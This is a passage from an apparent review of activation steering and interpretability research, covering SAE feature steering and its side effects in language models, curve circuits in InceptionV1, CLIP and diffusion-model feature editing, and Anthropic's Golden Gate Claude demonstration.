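Their main example is feature 26221 in Qwen3-1.7B. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because the model often writes phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions" in the texts that activate it most. They then asked eight questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 replies at each strength:

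| Strength | Replies with a disclaimer | Word variety relative to no push | Replies without recycled phrases | Replies flagged by a standard repetition detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0.94 | 89.6% | 0% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 1.00 | 92.7% | 0% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0.46 | 12.5% | 0% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0.16 | 0% | 2.1% |

Amplifying the feature cuts the rate of disclaimers from 87.5 per cent to zero, whereas the rate should rise if the feature simply controlled disclaimers. At +500 many replies sound like a contemplative philosopher, with lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". At +1000 that voice breaks down into loops. A test at −500 alone would have seemed to confirm the label, because suppressing the feature also reduces disclaimers.

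Only 12 of the 96 Qwen replies at +500 are free of recycled phrases, which weakens that example. A similarly labelled feature in Gemma 2 2B gives a cleaner one. At a strength of −200, the share of replies written as "we" rises from 5.6 to 100 per cent and the share with disclaimers falls from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, while word variety stays at 0.98 of normal. The new voice therefore appears alongside a disclaimer more often than it replaces one.

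A curve that rises and then falls can reflect damaged text rather than a second effect of the feature. For another Qwen feature, labelled "metaphysical questions", the share of replies with philosophical vocabulary fell from 51.4 per cent at +500 to 1.4 per cent at +1000, but 88.9 per cent of the replies at +1000 were loops or nonsense. A third feature, labelled "humans creating art", showed no such switch, and its share of replies with philosophical vocabulary rose steadily from 0 to 98.6 per cent between −1000 and +500. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance and found no further convincing switch. Nobody knows how common such switches are, because the rule also missed feature 26221 and Qwen's text was usually damaged at the strengths where a switch might appear.

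Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed feature 26221 and two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos", first separately and then together. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. When they suppressed all three at once, the model kept the layout of a recipe or instructions but filled it with meaningless placeholders, such as "Vc. 100+" in a soup recipe and "(CCL)" in the steps for changing a tyre. A strict detector found this placeholder text in 7 of 72 replies.

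Steering with three features at once adds up to a larger push, so the fair comparison is with single random directions at about twice the strength. At that strength, 50 random directions produced placeholder text in 6 of 2,400 replies, and three of those six were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the rate of placeholder text are 4.8 to 18.7 per cent for the three features and 0.1 to 0.5 per cent for the random directions. However, the seven replies with the three features came from only three prompts, four of them from the tomato soup recipe, so they aren't independent observations. On that recipe alone, the counts were 4 of 12 replies for the three features and 2 of 400 for the random directions.

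Other groups of three features, matched for size, produced no placeholder text in 360 replies. But the standard repetition detector flagged between 8 and 54 per cent of their replies, compared with 4 per cent for the original three. The original group is therefore unusual because it produces placeholder text, not because it damages text more than other groups do.

The evidence is weaker that the three features together have an effect that one alone can't produce. When the push was matched in size, suppressing only the "philosophy of mind" feature gave placeholder text in 1 of 90 replies, and its confidence interval overlaps slightly with the group's. On Llama 3.1 8B, where the SAE was trained on the same model that the researchers steered, suppressing one feature with a matched push reduced word variety as much as suppressing three. Suppressing three features therefore looked more damaging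 than suppressing one partly because the push was larger.

### Why repetition detectors miss damaged text

The standard detector flags a reply if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains 21 identical characters in a row. A reply that keeps returning to the phrase "I ponder on the nature of" passes all three tests. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified their three features together, the detector flagged none of the replies to recipe, engine and tyre prompts. Yet word variety had fallen to 35% of normal, and every reply counted as damaged under their stricter standard.

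They measured variety with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "The soup is hot and the soup is good" has six different words out of nine, for a ratio of 0.67. They compared each ratio with that of the model's normal replies to the same prompts, because lists and instructions naturally repeat words. The random pushes were clearly harmful by this measure, reducing word variety to 0.65 of normal.

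Another common check measures the unsteered model's loss on the steered text and fails text whose loss is too high. This check turned out to pass bad text and fail good text. One feature produced little more than ", I, as, have, no", yet it passed with only 1.3 times the normal loss, because recycled phrases are easy to predict. The philosopher's voice had 6.8 times the normal loss and failed, because a change of voice is hard to predict even when the writing is good.

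Word variety can mislead as well. One of the unrelated groups of three features had a word-variety ratio of 1.17, above normal, but the repetition detector flagged 54 per cent of its replies. The two measures detect different failures, so it makes sense to use both and to read a sample of the text. Judge models need checking too. Luo and colleagues compared theirs with three human raters. It scored 0.56, below the 0.80 they had required, so they didn't rely on its verdicts.

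Excluding failed replies can also hide side effects. Raj excluded 12 of 288 sets of free-text replies, all from one model, because at least one reply in each set never ended. This is reasonable when rating content, but an endless reply is also a side effect.

### Side effects on other behaviours and tasks

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity that steering should have. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its overall abilities. Control specificity means closely related properties don't change, and robust specificity means they still don't change on unfamiliar inputs. They note that most earlier studies test only general specificity. For the sentiment direction, a general test might use school science questions, and a control test might check whether the model still identifies a review's genre.

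Steering a model towards one behaviour usually seems to change related behaviours too. Ong and colleagues steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and had a judge model rate the replies for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, depending on the model, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation. Blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviours, so some of the individual effects may be artefacts of the judge model's ratings.

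For each behaviour, Raj chose the steering that had the strongest effect without lowering the score on any of three tests of knowledge and reasoning by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Under the 1-point limit, the best choice was often not to steer. Under the 3-point limit, some steering was possible in 55 of 56 combinations, and 40 of those still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit on new questions.

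The budget protected only the abilities that Raj tested during selection. On a mathematics test not used for selection, accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, although with 64 questions the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, saw a similar problem when they steered models towards one task and tested them on eleven. Scores barely changed on broad tests but could fall much further on narrow ones. A stable score on a broad benchmark is therefore weak evidence that any particular skill is intact.

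The intended effect of steering may carry over to new prompts while the side effects grow. In Raj's multiple-choice tests, the average effect was almost identical on the questions used for selection and on new ones (12.5 and 12.4 points). *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) moved from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. Difference-in-means steering on Gemma 2 2B raised the target concept by about 0.31 points on a two-point scale both in English and in the new languages, but the loss of fluency more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58. Relevance to the instruction fell more in the new languages for 11 of the 13 methods compared.

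### Predicting side effects

Predicting which steering directions will cause side effects would save a lot of testing. Cosine similarity between two steering vectors, the usual shortcut, explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects in experiments by Ong and colleagues. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while the side effects often depend on which of the two vectors is used to steer. In one Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

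Ong and colleagues did better by estimating what a push turns into a few layers later. From ordinary, unsteered text they learned a matrix *W* that predicts later activations from earlier ones, and a probe *r*<sub>j</sub> that recognises behaviour *j*. The forecast for steering with *v*<sub>i</sub> is

$$\hat M_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i)$$

For the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right in 68 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. The forecast is useful for deciding what to test first, but it can't replace the tests because it gets the direction of these effects wrong in roughly a quarter of cases.

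Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which SAE features steer cleanly, using 300 features in each of four models. Duan defined clean steering by two measures. Stability is how consistently a feature changes the next-token scores across *n* contexts. If Δ<sub>i</sub> is the list of changes in context *i* and Δ̄ is their average,

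$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\right|$$

Because *S* uses the absolute value of each cosine, it can be high even when a feature pushes in opposite directions in different contexts. Suppose a feature changes two token scores by (3, 0) in one context and (−1, 0) in another. The average change is (1, 0), the cosines with that average are 1 and −1, and *S* is 1, the maximum. Duan also reports a signed version, which is 0 in this example, but uses the absolute version to test the predictions.

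Collateral spread is the average number of later SAE features that change by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of the change in token scores. If steering moves 20 later features and changes the scores by 10, the spread is 2.

Duan predicted both measures from properties that can be measured without steering. These included how closely other features' decoder directions surround a feature's own ("crowding"), which features tend to fire with it, and how strongly it directly affects the output tokens. The best single predictor of collateral spread was crowding in GPT-2 Small and the direct effect on tokens in Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, the strongest correlation for either measure was between the length of the encoder vector and signed stability. None of these correlations exceeded 0.47.

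The more practical test was whether a model trained on some features could pick clean ones from the rest. Duan compared the features with the best and worst predictions on new text:

| Model | Stability, predicted clean vs messy | Collateral spread, predicted clean vs messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (not significant) |
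| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 vs 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

The predictions improved both measures only in GPT-2, and the improvement in collateral spread there isn't significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Gemma, the features predicted to be clean were slightly less stable. In Llama, the predictions improved collateral spread with the original SAE but stability with a larger one. Someone using this method would therefore have to refit and recheck it for each model and SAE. Each group had only 25 to 32 features, and Duan measured internal changes and next-token scores after a push on one token. Whether the selected features also produce better text is still untested.

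### A checklist for reading a steering result

- How many directions, layers and strengths did the researchers try before they found this one? A striking example may be the best of hundreds.
- What did the model do on the same prompts with no push, and with several random directions? Check whether the researchers matched the random pushes by length or by how much they disturb unrelated text.
- Did directions for other concepts have the same effect?
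- Did the opposite push have the opposite effect? If both signs change the output in the same way, suspect general damage.
- Do the results cover several strengths, including zero? One strength can't distinguish a steady rise from a hump.
- If the researchers combined several features, did they compare them with a single push of the same total size?
- Did anyone read the text or measure its word variety, and what happened to replies that failed or never ended?
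- Which related behaviours and narrow skills did the researchers test, besides a broad benchmark?
- Do the reported numbers come from prompts that played no part in choosing the direction, layer or strength?

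## Image models: from recognising objects to editing generated pictures

A researcher who understands how part of a network works should be able to build a replacement for it without copying the original. Few hypotheses about language models are precise enough for anyone to try this, but one small group of neurons in InceptionV1, an old Google image classifier, is understood well enough.

### Curve detectors written by hand

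Ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 respond to curved lines and edges, each most strongly at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested that description in *Curve Detectors*. Many of the photographs that most activate one of the ten, neuron 379, show clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The researchers traced which parts of each photograph contributed to the neuron's activation and found that it came from the curved outlines. They also drew plain artificial curves, some of which raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average.

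Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. Strong activations reliably came from curves. But the neuron fires weakly far more often than it fires strongly, and images he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for only about 55 per cent of its total activation. The researchers attributed the rest to noise and labelling errors, because tracing the activation often revealed faint curves he had missed. That is plausible, but a minor second function is harder to rule out than it would seem from the strong activations alone.

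In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then worked out how the network computes the ten neurons' responses. The earliest layers detect small edges, later ones join these into lines and rough curves, and the ten neurons join those into full curves. At each stage, a detector has positive weights for smaller pieces that lie along its own shape and negative weights for pieces that bend the opposite way.

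A toy example shows why this works. Suppose a curve detector checks three points along an arc. At each point it adds 1 if a piece there follows the arc and subtracts 1 if the piece bends the opposite way. It then adds a constant of −2 to the total. The right arc matches at all three points and gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the detector fires. A straight line matches only at the middle point and gives 1 − 2 = −1, while an arc bending the other way gives −3 − 2 = −5. ReLU turns both negative results into zero.

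The other detectors use rotated versions of the same pattern of weights. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in his Alignment Newsletter, estimates that this symmetry cuts what one has to understand by a factor of about 50. The team wrote a small program that set about 50,000 parameters, the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. According to Shah, the author who set the weights did so without looking at the original network. The hand-written neurons responded much like the trained ones to artificial curves over a range of sizes and orientations.

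Writing the weights is a more demanding test than ablation. Switching off a neuron shows whether it matters, even if the researcher has only a vague idea of how it works. To write the weights, the researcher must specify the sign and rough size of every connection, and no trained weights are left to make up for a mistake. If the hypothesis had left out the negative weights, for example, the artificial neurons would have fired on too many shapes.

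The copy also showed that the hypothesis was incomplete. The trained neurons largely ignore colour, brightness and texture, but Shah notes that the hand-written ones were not robust to colour and texture. So the algorithm explains how the network detects the shape, but not everything that lets the network find it in a photograph.

Matching responses to artificial curves also doesn't establish that the rest of the classifier could use the replacements, because photographs are full of the colours and textures on which the two sets differ. For that, one would put the hand-written neurons where the trained ones were and measure how much accuracy returns:

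$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{hand-written}} - A_{\text{removed}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{removed}}}$$

To take an invented example, if accuracy fell from 70 to 64 per cent when the curve neurons were removed and rose to 68 per cent with the replacements, the hand-written weights would have recovered two thirds of the loss. If they recovered only a small share, the result would be hard to interpret, because the algorithm might be wrong or might only lack the part that handles texture.

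The network has other curve detectors besides these ten neurons. The ten neurons' preferred orientations leave gaps, and the original team thought neurons that respond to two orientations at once partly filled them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the early layers and found more curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons, with orientations in these gaps. If the classifier still handled some curves after the ten neurons were removed, these other detectors would be one likely reason.

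Writing every weight by hand would take far more work for higher-level features, but researchers can still use a circuit to make a specific prediction. Olah and colleagues described separate pathways in InceptionV1 for dog heads facing left and facing right, which inhibit each other before a later layer combines them. When they removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the classifier misclassified animals facing right. A general loss of accuracy would have been much weaker evidence, because almost any damage can cause that. The natural control is to check that the network still recognises animals facing left.

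### The car in the dog neurons

One circuit in InceptionV1 strongly influenced how researchers choose what to change. The network built a car detector from wheels and windows, then seemed to spread the car signal over several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues introduced the term "superposition" to describe this.

Suppose three of these neurons have activations of (1, 1, 1) for a dog and (1, 1, 0) for a car. A later neuron with weights (1, 1, −2) would compute 0 for the dog and 2 for the car, recovering the car signal exactly. One with weights (1, 1, 1) would compute 3 for the dog and 2 for the car, so it would not work as a car detector. The superposition account therefore requires later neurons like the first, which distinguish the car by its combination of activations.

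Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, has re-examined it and concludes that "nothing reads that combination". He thinks the neurons were doing something more ordinary, generalising and combining related signals, which the team misread as a hidden code. He says this was the only such circuit the team published and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of nobody who has published another.

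Simple ablation could not have settled this, because switching off all three neurons would harm car recognition under superposition and also if the first two each helped to recognise cars in their own right. A better test is to switch *on* the third neuron while the network processes an image of a car. If a later neuron uses the weights (1, 1, −2), its car reading should fall from 2 to 0. If later neurons use the first two signals separately, the change should matter much less.

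Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with more modern architectural features but the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100 per cent. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car that splits into several in a larger network. The small versions did not have more neurons like the one for cats and cars, as they should have if networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons.

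This is good evidence that scarcity does not explain InceptionV1's strangest neurons. It is weaker evidence about networks in general, and Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. It makes little difference to someone editing the original InceptionV1, because switching off the dog neurons may affect how it recognises cars whichever explanation is right.

### Steering an image encoder

An image encoder turns a picture into a vector that other software can use. The best known is CLIP, and writing in a picture can easily change how CLIP classifies it. Shah describes an experiment in which researchers taped a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. But in another experiment he summarises, adding a handwritten label with the correct answer to each test picture raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.4 to 100 per cent.

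Researchers can use SAE features to suppress this influence, as Labarta and colleagues did with the word "regular" in the melanoma diagnosis. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried this more systematically in *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*. By their measure, only 10 to 15 per cent of neurons and SAE features could steer CLIP's output, but an SAE has many more features than the model has neurons, so it provided thousands more steerable units. Suppressing selected features made CLIP more resistant to misleading text, most effectively in the middle layers.

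A corrected label doesn't show how the intervention worked. Shah points out that CLIP may well recognise both the apple and the piece of paper, but have to pick one because the test allows only one answer. Better-worded captions greatly reduce the error without any change to the network. So if suppressing a text feature restores the answer "apple", it may have stopped CLIP from reading the paper, or only changed which of the two recognised objects CLIP picked. Offering the caption "an apple with a label that says iPod" would help distinguish these explanations, since CLIP should no longer favour that caption if it can't read the label.

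### Removing trees and adding doors

Intervening in an image generator produces a new picture, so the experimenter can see what changed and where, whereas intervening in a classifier only changes some scores. Much of this work on generators began with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a picture in one pass. Researchers train a GAN against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from photographs.

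Bau and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for units inside a GAN that correspond to objects. They had a separate model mark which parts of each generated picture showed, say, a tree, and compared this area *T* with the area *U* where a unit was strongly active:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|U \cap T|}{|U \cup T|}$$

If the unit is active in 100 places, the tree covers 120 and the two overlap in 80, the score is 80/140, or 0.57. A high score shows only a correlation, so the next step was to change the units directly. Setting the tree units to zero removed trees from generated pictures of churches, and raising other units at a chosen spot could insert an object there.

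Insertion worked only in plausible places. When Bau and colleagues raised the activation of the door units on the wall of a building, a door appeared, but doing the same in the sky had little or no effect. Later layers evidently combine the door signal with its surroundings. A better hypothesis is therefore that the units cause a door where the surroundings would allow one. A test in the wrong part of the picture would seem to refute the simpler hypothesis that the units cause doors.

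### SAE features in diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation, and researchers now mostly use SAEs instead of searching through single units. In *One-Step Is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on several layers of SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can generate a picture in very few steps. To edit a picture, they could generate a second one with the desired change, compare the two sets of SAE activations, and transfer the features that differed. They also produced images from features alone.

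Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, studied FLUX.1, a much larger model with 12 billion parameters. This diffusion transformer divides the picture into a grid and keeps a separate residual stream for each cell, much as a language model does for each token. To steer it, they added a feature's decoder direction to the streams of the cells in a rectangular area of the picture.

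The effect often matched the images that most activated the feature, but only when the prompt already suited it. A feature for anime style changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". This resembles the doors that appear only on walls. Steering against a feature was less useful, since it could remove only small details and needed much more complex prompts. Shabalin and colleagues illustrate these effects with examples, so it's hard to say how often a randomly chosen feature would work.

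They pushed during only the first five of seven denoising steps, because pushing at all seven left visible artefacts. This may be because they had trained their SAEs on pictures generated in a single step from pure noise, so the directions may fit later steps less well. The model may also have too few steps left to blend a late change into the picture. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) found that interventions could change a picture's composition in the early steps and its style in the middle ones, but only fine texture near the end. A hypothesis about a diffusion model therefore has to state the denoising step as well as the layer.

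### D-Scope and the red dress

A person who wants to turn a dress red usually has no second picture to compare with, and nobody has labelled most of the features. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, therefore search for features by the pictures that activate them. They generate 10,000 pictures and record, for each feature, the 64 in which it fires most strongly. From each of these they cut out a small patch around the place where it fired. SigLIP 2, a model that represents pictures and text as vectors in the same space, turns each patch *P*<sub>ij</sub> into a vector *E*(*P*<sub>ij</sub>) of length 1. The average of these vectors, weighted by the activations *a*<sub>ij</sub>, describes what feature *i* responds to:

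$$v_i \propto \sum_{j=1}^{64} a_{ij}\, E(P_{ij})$$

The simplest search turns "red dress" into a vector *t* and picks the feature whose *v*<sub>i</sub> is most similar to *t*. This may find a feature for dresses, when the picture already has a dress and only its colour should change. To avoid this, a contrastive search first subtracts the vector for "dress" from *t*.

Suppose the space has only two coordinates, one for dresses and one for redness, with "dress" at (1, 0) and "red dress" at (0.8, 0.6). A dress feature at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.8 with "red dress", and a redness feature at (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.6, so the direct search picks the dress feature. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" leaves (−0.2, 0.6), or about (−0.32, 0.95) after scaling to length 1. The similarity is now −0.32 for the dress feature and 0.95 for the redness feature, so the search picks the redness feature.

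To make the edit, Xu and colleagues first generate the picture normally and have a segmentation model outline the dress. They then generate it again from the same prompt and the same starting noise, and at every denoising step *t* they change the activation at each position *p*:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

*M*<sub>p</sub> is the mask, which is 1 inside the dress and 0 elsewhere. The vector *û* is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1, and *R*(*t*) is the typical length of an activation at that step, measured on 200 unmodified pictures. The strength ρ is therefore a fraction of the typical length. If *R*(*t*) is 200 and ρ is 0.15, every position in the dress receives a push of length 30. Without this scaling, the relative strength of the push would change from step to step, because activations can grow considerably during denoising (by up to about ten times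 in FLUX.1).

They use SigLIP 2 to measure how much more similar the region around the dress has become to the words "red dress". They measure how much the rest of the picture has changed with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in an image classifier. In the red-dress example, raising the strength ρ from 0.15 to 0.30 did not increase the similarity to "red dress" but nearly doubled the change elsewhere, so only the LPIPS measurement gave a reason to prefer the lower strength.

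The full benchmark pairs each of 100 target changes, such as a metal chair, curly hair or an open umbrella, with ten prompts, giving 1,000 cases. Half of the prompts leave the attribute open, and the other half contradict the target, for example by asking for a green dress. Xu and colleagues compare their single feature with two references. The "dense" reference generates a picture from the desired prompt, takes the average difference in activations within the region, and shifts the activations in that direction. It uses the same mask as the single feature but needs a picture of the desired result. The other reference generates a new picture from the desired prompt.

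The table gives the gain in the target region and, in brackets, the change elsewhere. Both are multiplied by 1,000. The feature column uses contrastive search with the SAE that gave the highest gain.

| Image generator | One SAE feature | Dense reference | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 33.4 (166) | 38.8 (147) | 37.9 (393) |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 22.6 (54) | 29.0 (60) | 36.4 (290) |
| SANA (more steps) | 30.0 (242) | 34.8 (219) | 39.3 (421) |

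The best feature reached 86 per cent of the dense reference's gain on two of the generators and 78 per cent on Nitro. The averages over all 15 SAEs tested on each generator were 79, 69 and 82 per cent. That is impressive for one direction found from a few words. The feature achieved 88 per cent of a new prompt's gain on SANA-Sprint, but only 62 per cent on Nitro. The new prompt changed the rest of the picture far more, but this comparison is uneven because the new prompt had no mask.

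Contrastive search beat direct search with every SAE on every generator. The average gain rose from 21.8 to 30.6 on SANA-Sprint and from 19.8 to 28.4 on the slower SANA model, but only from 17.9 to 19.9 on Nitro. Contrastive search did not reliably reduce changes to the rest of the picture, which fell with 14 of the 15 SAEs on Nitro but rose with all 15 on the slower SANA model. This fits the distinction Arad and colleagues drew in language models between what activates a feature and what the feature does, since the search selects features only by what activates them. Colours and patterns were easier to change than shapes or states, such as whether an umbrella is open.

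The reported gains are probably somewhat too high. SigLIP 2 finds the feature, scores the result and picks the best of ten strengths for each case, so the gains favour whatever it scores highly. The benchmark also doesn't test random directions, and keeping the best of ten would raise their scores too. The comparison between the two kinds of search is more reliable, because both had ten tries per case and the same scorer. The difference between them on the SANA models suggests that the choice of feature matters, and that the gain doesn't come only from disturbing the dress.

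When Xu and colleagues tried to suppress artistic styles, they ran a control with the wrong feature. They used the best SAE among those that left other styles and objects at least 90 per cent recognisable. Suppressing one feature stopped a classifier from recognising the target style in 53.8 per cent of SANA-Sprint pictures and 44.0 per cent of Nitro pictures. When they suppressed the feature for a different style, the classifier failed to recognise the target style in 3.5 and 1.2 per cent of pictures, about as often as with no intervention.

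That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the control was easy to beat. The method acts only where the chosen feature is active above a threshold, and a feature for mosaics will seldom be active in a pencil drawing, so using the wrong feature may have changed the picture very little. A fairer control would have been a push of the same size, as in the language-model experiments. The results also varied a lot by style and model. On SANA-Sprint the method suppressed mosaics strongly and neon lines hardly at all, while on Nitro the reverse was true.

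### An SAE that reconstructs almost everything with few features

This kind of search can only find features that fire on enough pictures, and the usual measure of an SAE's quality doesn't show whether there are many. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs, covering two generators, five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the data. One of them, on an early layer of Nitro, had an explained variance of 0.9997. This measure compares the reconstruction error with the variance of the original activations:

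$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(X - \hat X)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

The reconstruction is almost perfect by this measure, but only about 280 of the SAE's 18,432 features (1.5 per cent) were active in the last 256,000 training positions. In a sample of 184 features, only one fired on enough pictures to be searchable.

The way Xu and colleagues compute the variance suggests how this can happen. They pool all the numbers in all the activations, so a constant difference between two coordinates counts as variance even though it carries no information about the picture. For example, if one coordinate is always 99 or 101 and another is always −1 or 1, the pooled mean is 50 and the pooled variance is 50² + 1 = 2,501. An SAE that outputs (100, 0) for every picture captures nothing that distinguishes one picture from another, but its error variance is only 1, so its explained variance is 1 − 1/2,501,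 or 0.9996.

Real activations can also vary enormously along a few directions, with a similar result. In FLUX.1, most of the variance lies in the first few dozen directions. Before Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the data to even this out, more than 99 per cent of their SAE features were dead (they almost never fired), although the SAEs still explained over 60 per cent of the variance. After rescaling, fewer than 30 per cent were dead.

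A simpler remedy is to start an SAE's constant term at the average activation, so that the features don't have to reproduce it. On the early Nitro layer, this raised the share of features in use from 1.5 to 7.4 per cent without changing explained variance to four decimal places. Depth mattered more, as the same type of SAE on a late layer of Nitro used all of its features, and nearly all of those sampled fired on enough pictures, although it explained less of the variance (0.945).

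Xu and colleagues steered with SAEs from a middle layer, so the benchmark did not include the 0.9997 dictionary, but some of the SAEs it did include had the same problem. On each generator, the three SAEs that steered worst were also the three with the fewest searchable features, as few as 373 on Nitro. More features helped only up to a point, and among the remaining SAEs on Nitro, those with more tended to steer slightly worse. A researcher who can't find a working feature for "red dress" should therefore check how many features the SAE uses before concluding that the model has no direction for red.

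### Locating side effects in the picture

An experimenter can compare steered and unsteered pictures place by place if both were generated from the same prompt and noise. If steering was supposed to change only a dress but also changed the wall behind it, the experimenter can see where the hypothesis failed. Replies from a language model are harder to compare this way, because one different word early in a reply can change every word after it, leaving no matching positions.

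The mask doesn't prevent such failures, because it limits only where the push enters the network. Attention in later layers carries information from the dress to the rest of the picture, and in a model that takes several steps, the altered picture is also the input to the next step. When Xu and colleagues used an SAE trained on SANA-Sprint on the slower SANA model, the target gain was nearly the same (28.8 instead of 31.7), but the change outside the region rose from 157 to 235. The dense reference showed a similar rise, from 147 to 219, so most of the extra disturbance probably comes from the generator rather than the SAE's features.

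The outside measure can also miss serious damage. It averages over everything outside the region, so a badly distorted hand that covers 1 per cent of that area, with a local distance of 0.5, adds only 0.005 to the score, while averages in the benchmark range from about 0.05 to 0.25. A map of the changes would show the distortion at once. Inside the mask, the benchmark checks only whether the region looks more like the target words, so an edit that turns a long dress red but also shortens it could still score well. The outside measure would also count some correct changes as damage. For example, if the woman is standing in front of a mirror, the dress should turn red in her reflection too.

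Experimenters can also move the mask, which gives them a control with no close equivalent in text. If a direction stands for red, applying it to the wall should produce a red wall. If part of a dress appears there instead, the direction represents the dress as well as the colour. If nothing happens, the direction may be like the door units, which only have an effect in suitable surroundings.

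## Language models: changing one concept or trait

### Golden Gate Claude

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had raised one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature to a very high value, without instructing the model to behave this way or training it further. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

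The bridge feature came from Templeton and colleagues, who trained three SAEs on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. It is number 31,164,353 in the largest SAE. Templeton and colleagues presented it as one of four examples with straightforward interpretations, so it isn't typical. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

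The feature's strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, and some of its weaker ones were on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. To check that it didn't depend on English words, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in other languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

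The label fits less well at low activation values. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates from a published graph that "Golden Gate Bridge" describes fewer than 10 per cent of the cases where the feature is active. If the feature were used as a detector, most of its detections would therefore be false. This matters less for steering, because Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to 10 times its highest recorded value, far above the range where its meaning is unclear.

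When asked about its physical form, the model normally replied that it was an AI and had none. With the feature clamped, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic concluded that such features "causally shape the model's behavior" as well as correlating with concepts in the text.

The topic of the replies is good evidence for part of that claim, even without a control run, because a random direction would almost never make a model write about this particular bridge. The claim to *be* the bridge is weaker evidence, because about 4 per cent of arbitrary pushes in the single-neuron survey also made a model claim to be something other than an AI.

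On the causal ladder, the demonstration is an intervention, but it only tests values that the feature never takes on its own. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go outside the normal range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because several related features are normally active together, while they changed only one. If so, the bridge feature may have little effect by itself at its ordinary strength. To find out whether the model relies on it, one would have to switch it off and ask ordinary questions about the bridge, such as which city it is in, and the model might well still answer correctly.

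### Features for bugs and addition

Two less famous features from the same work led to more specific predictions. One fires on errors in computer code, including the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages and division by zero. It did not fire on the same misspelling in directions written in English.

Templeton and colleagues steered this feature in both directions. With the feature set to 3 times its maximum activation, the model invented an error message for a correct program that added 1 and 2. With it set to −5 times the maximum, the model read a program with the misspelling and gave the output as 3, which the program would have produced without the bug. General damage to the model could explain the false error message, but not easily the correct sum. With a small change to the prompt, the model also rewrote the function without the mistake, though this depended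 on the exact wording.

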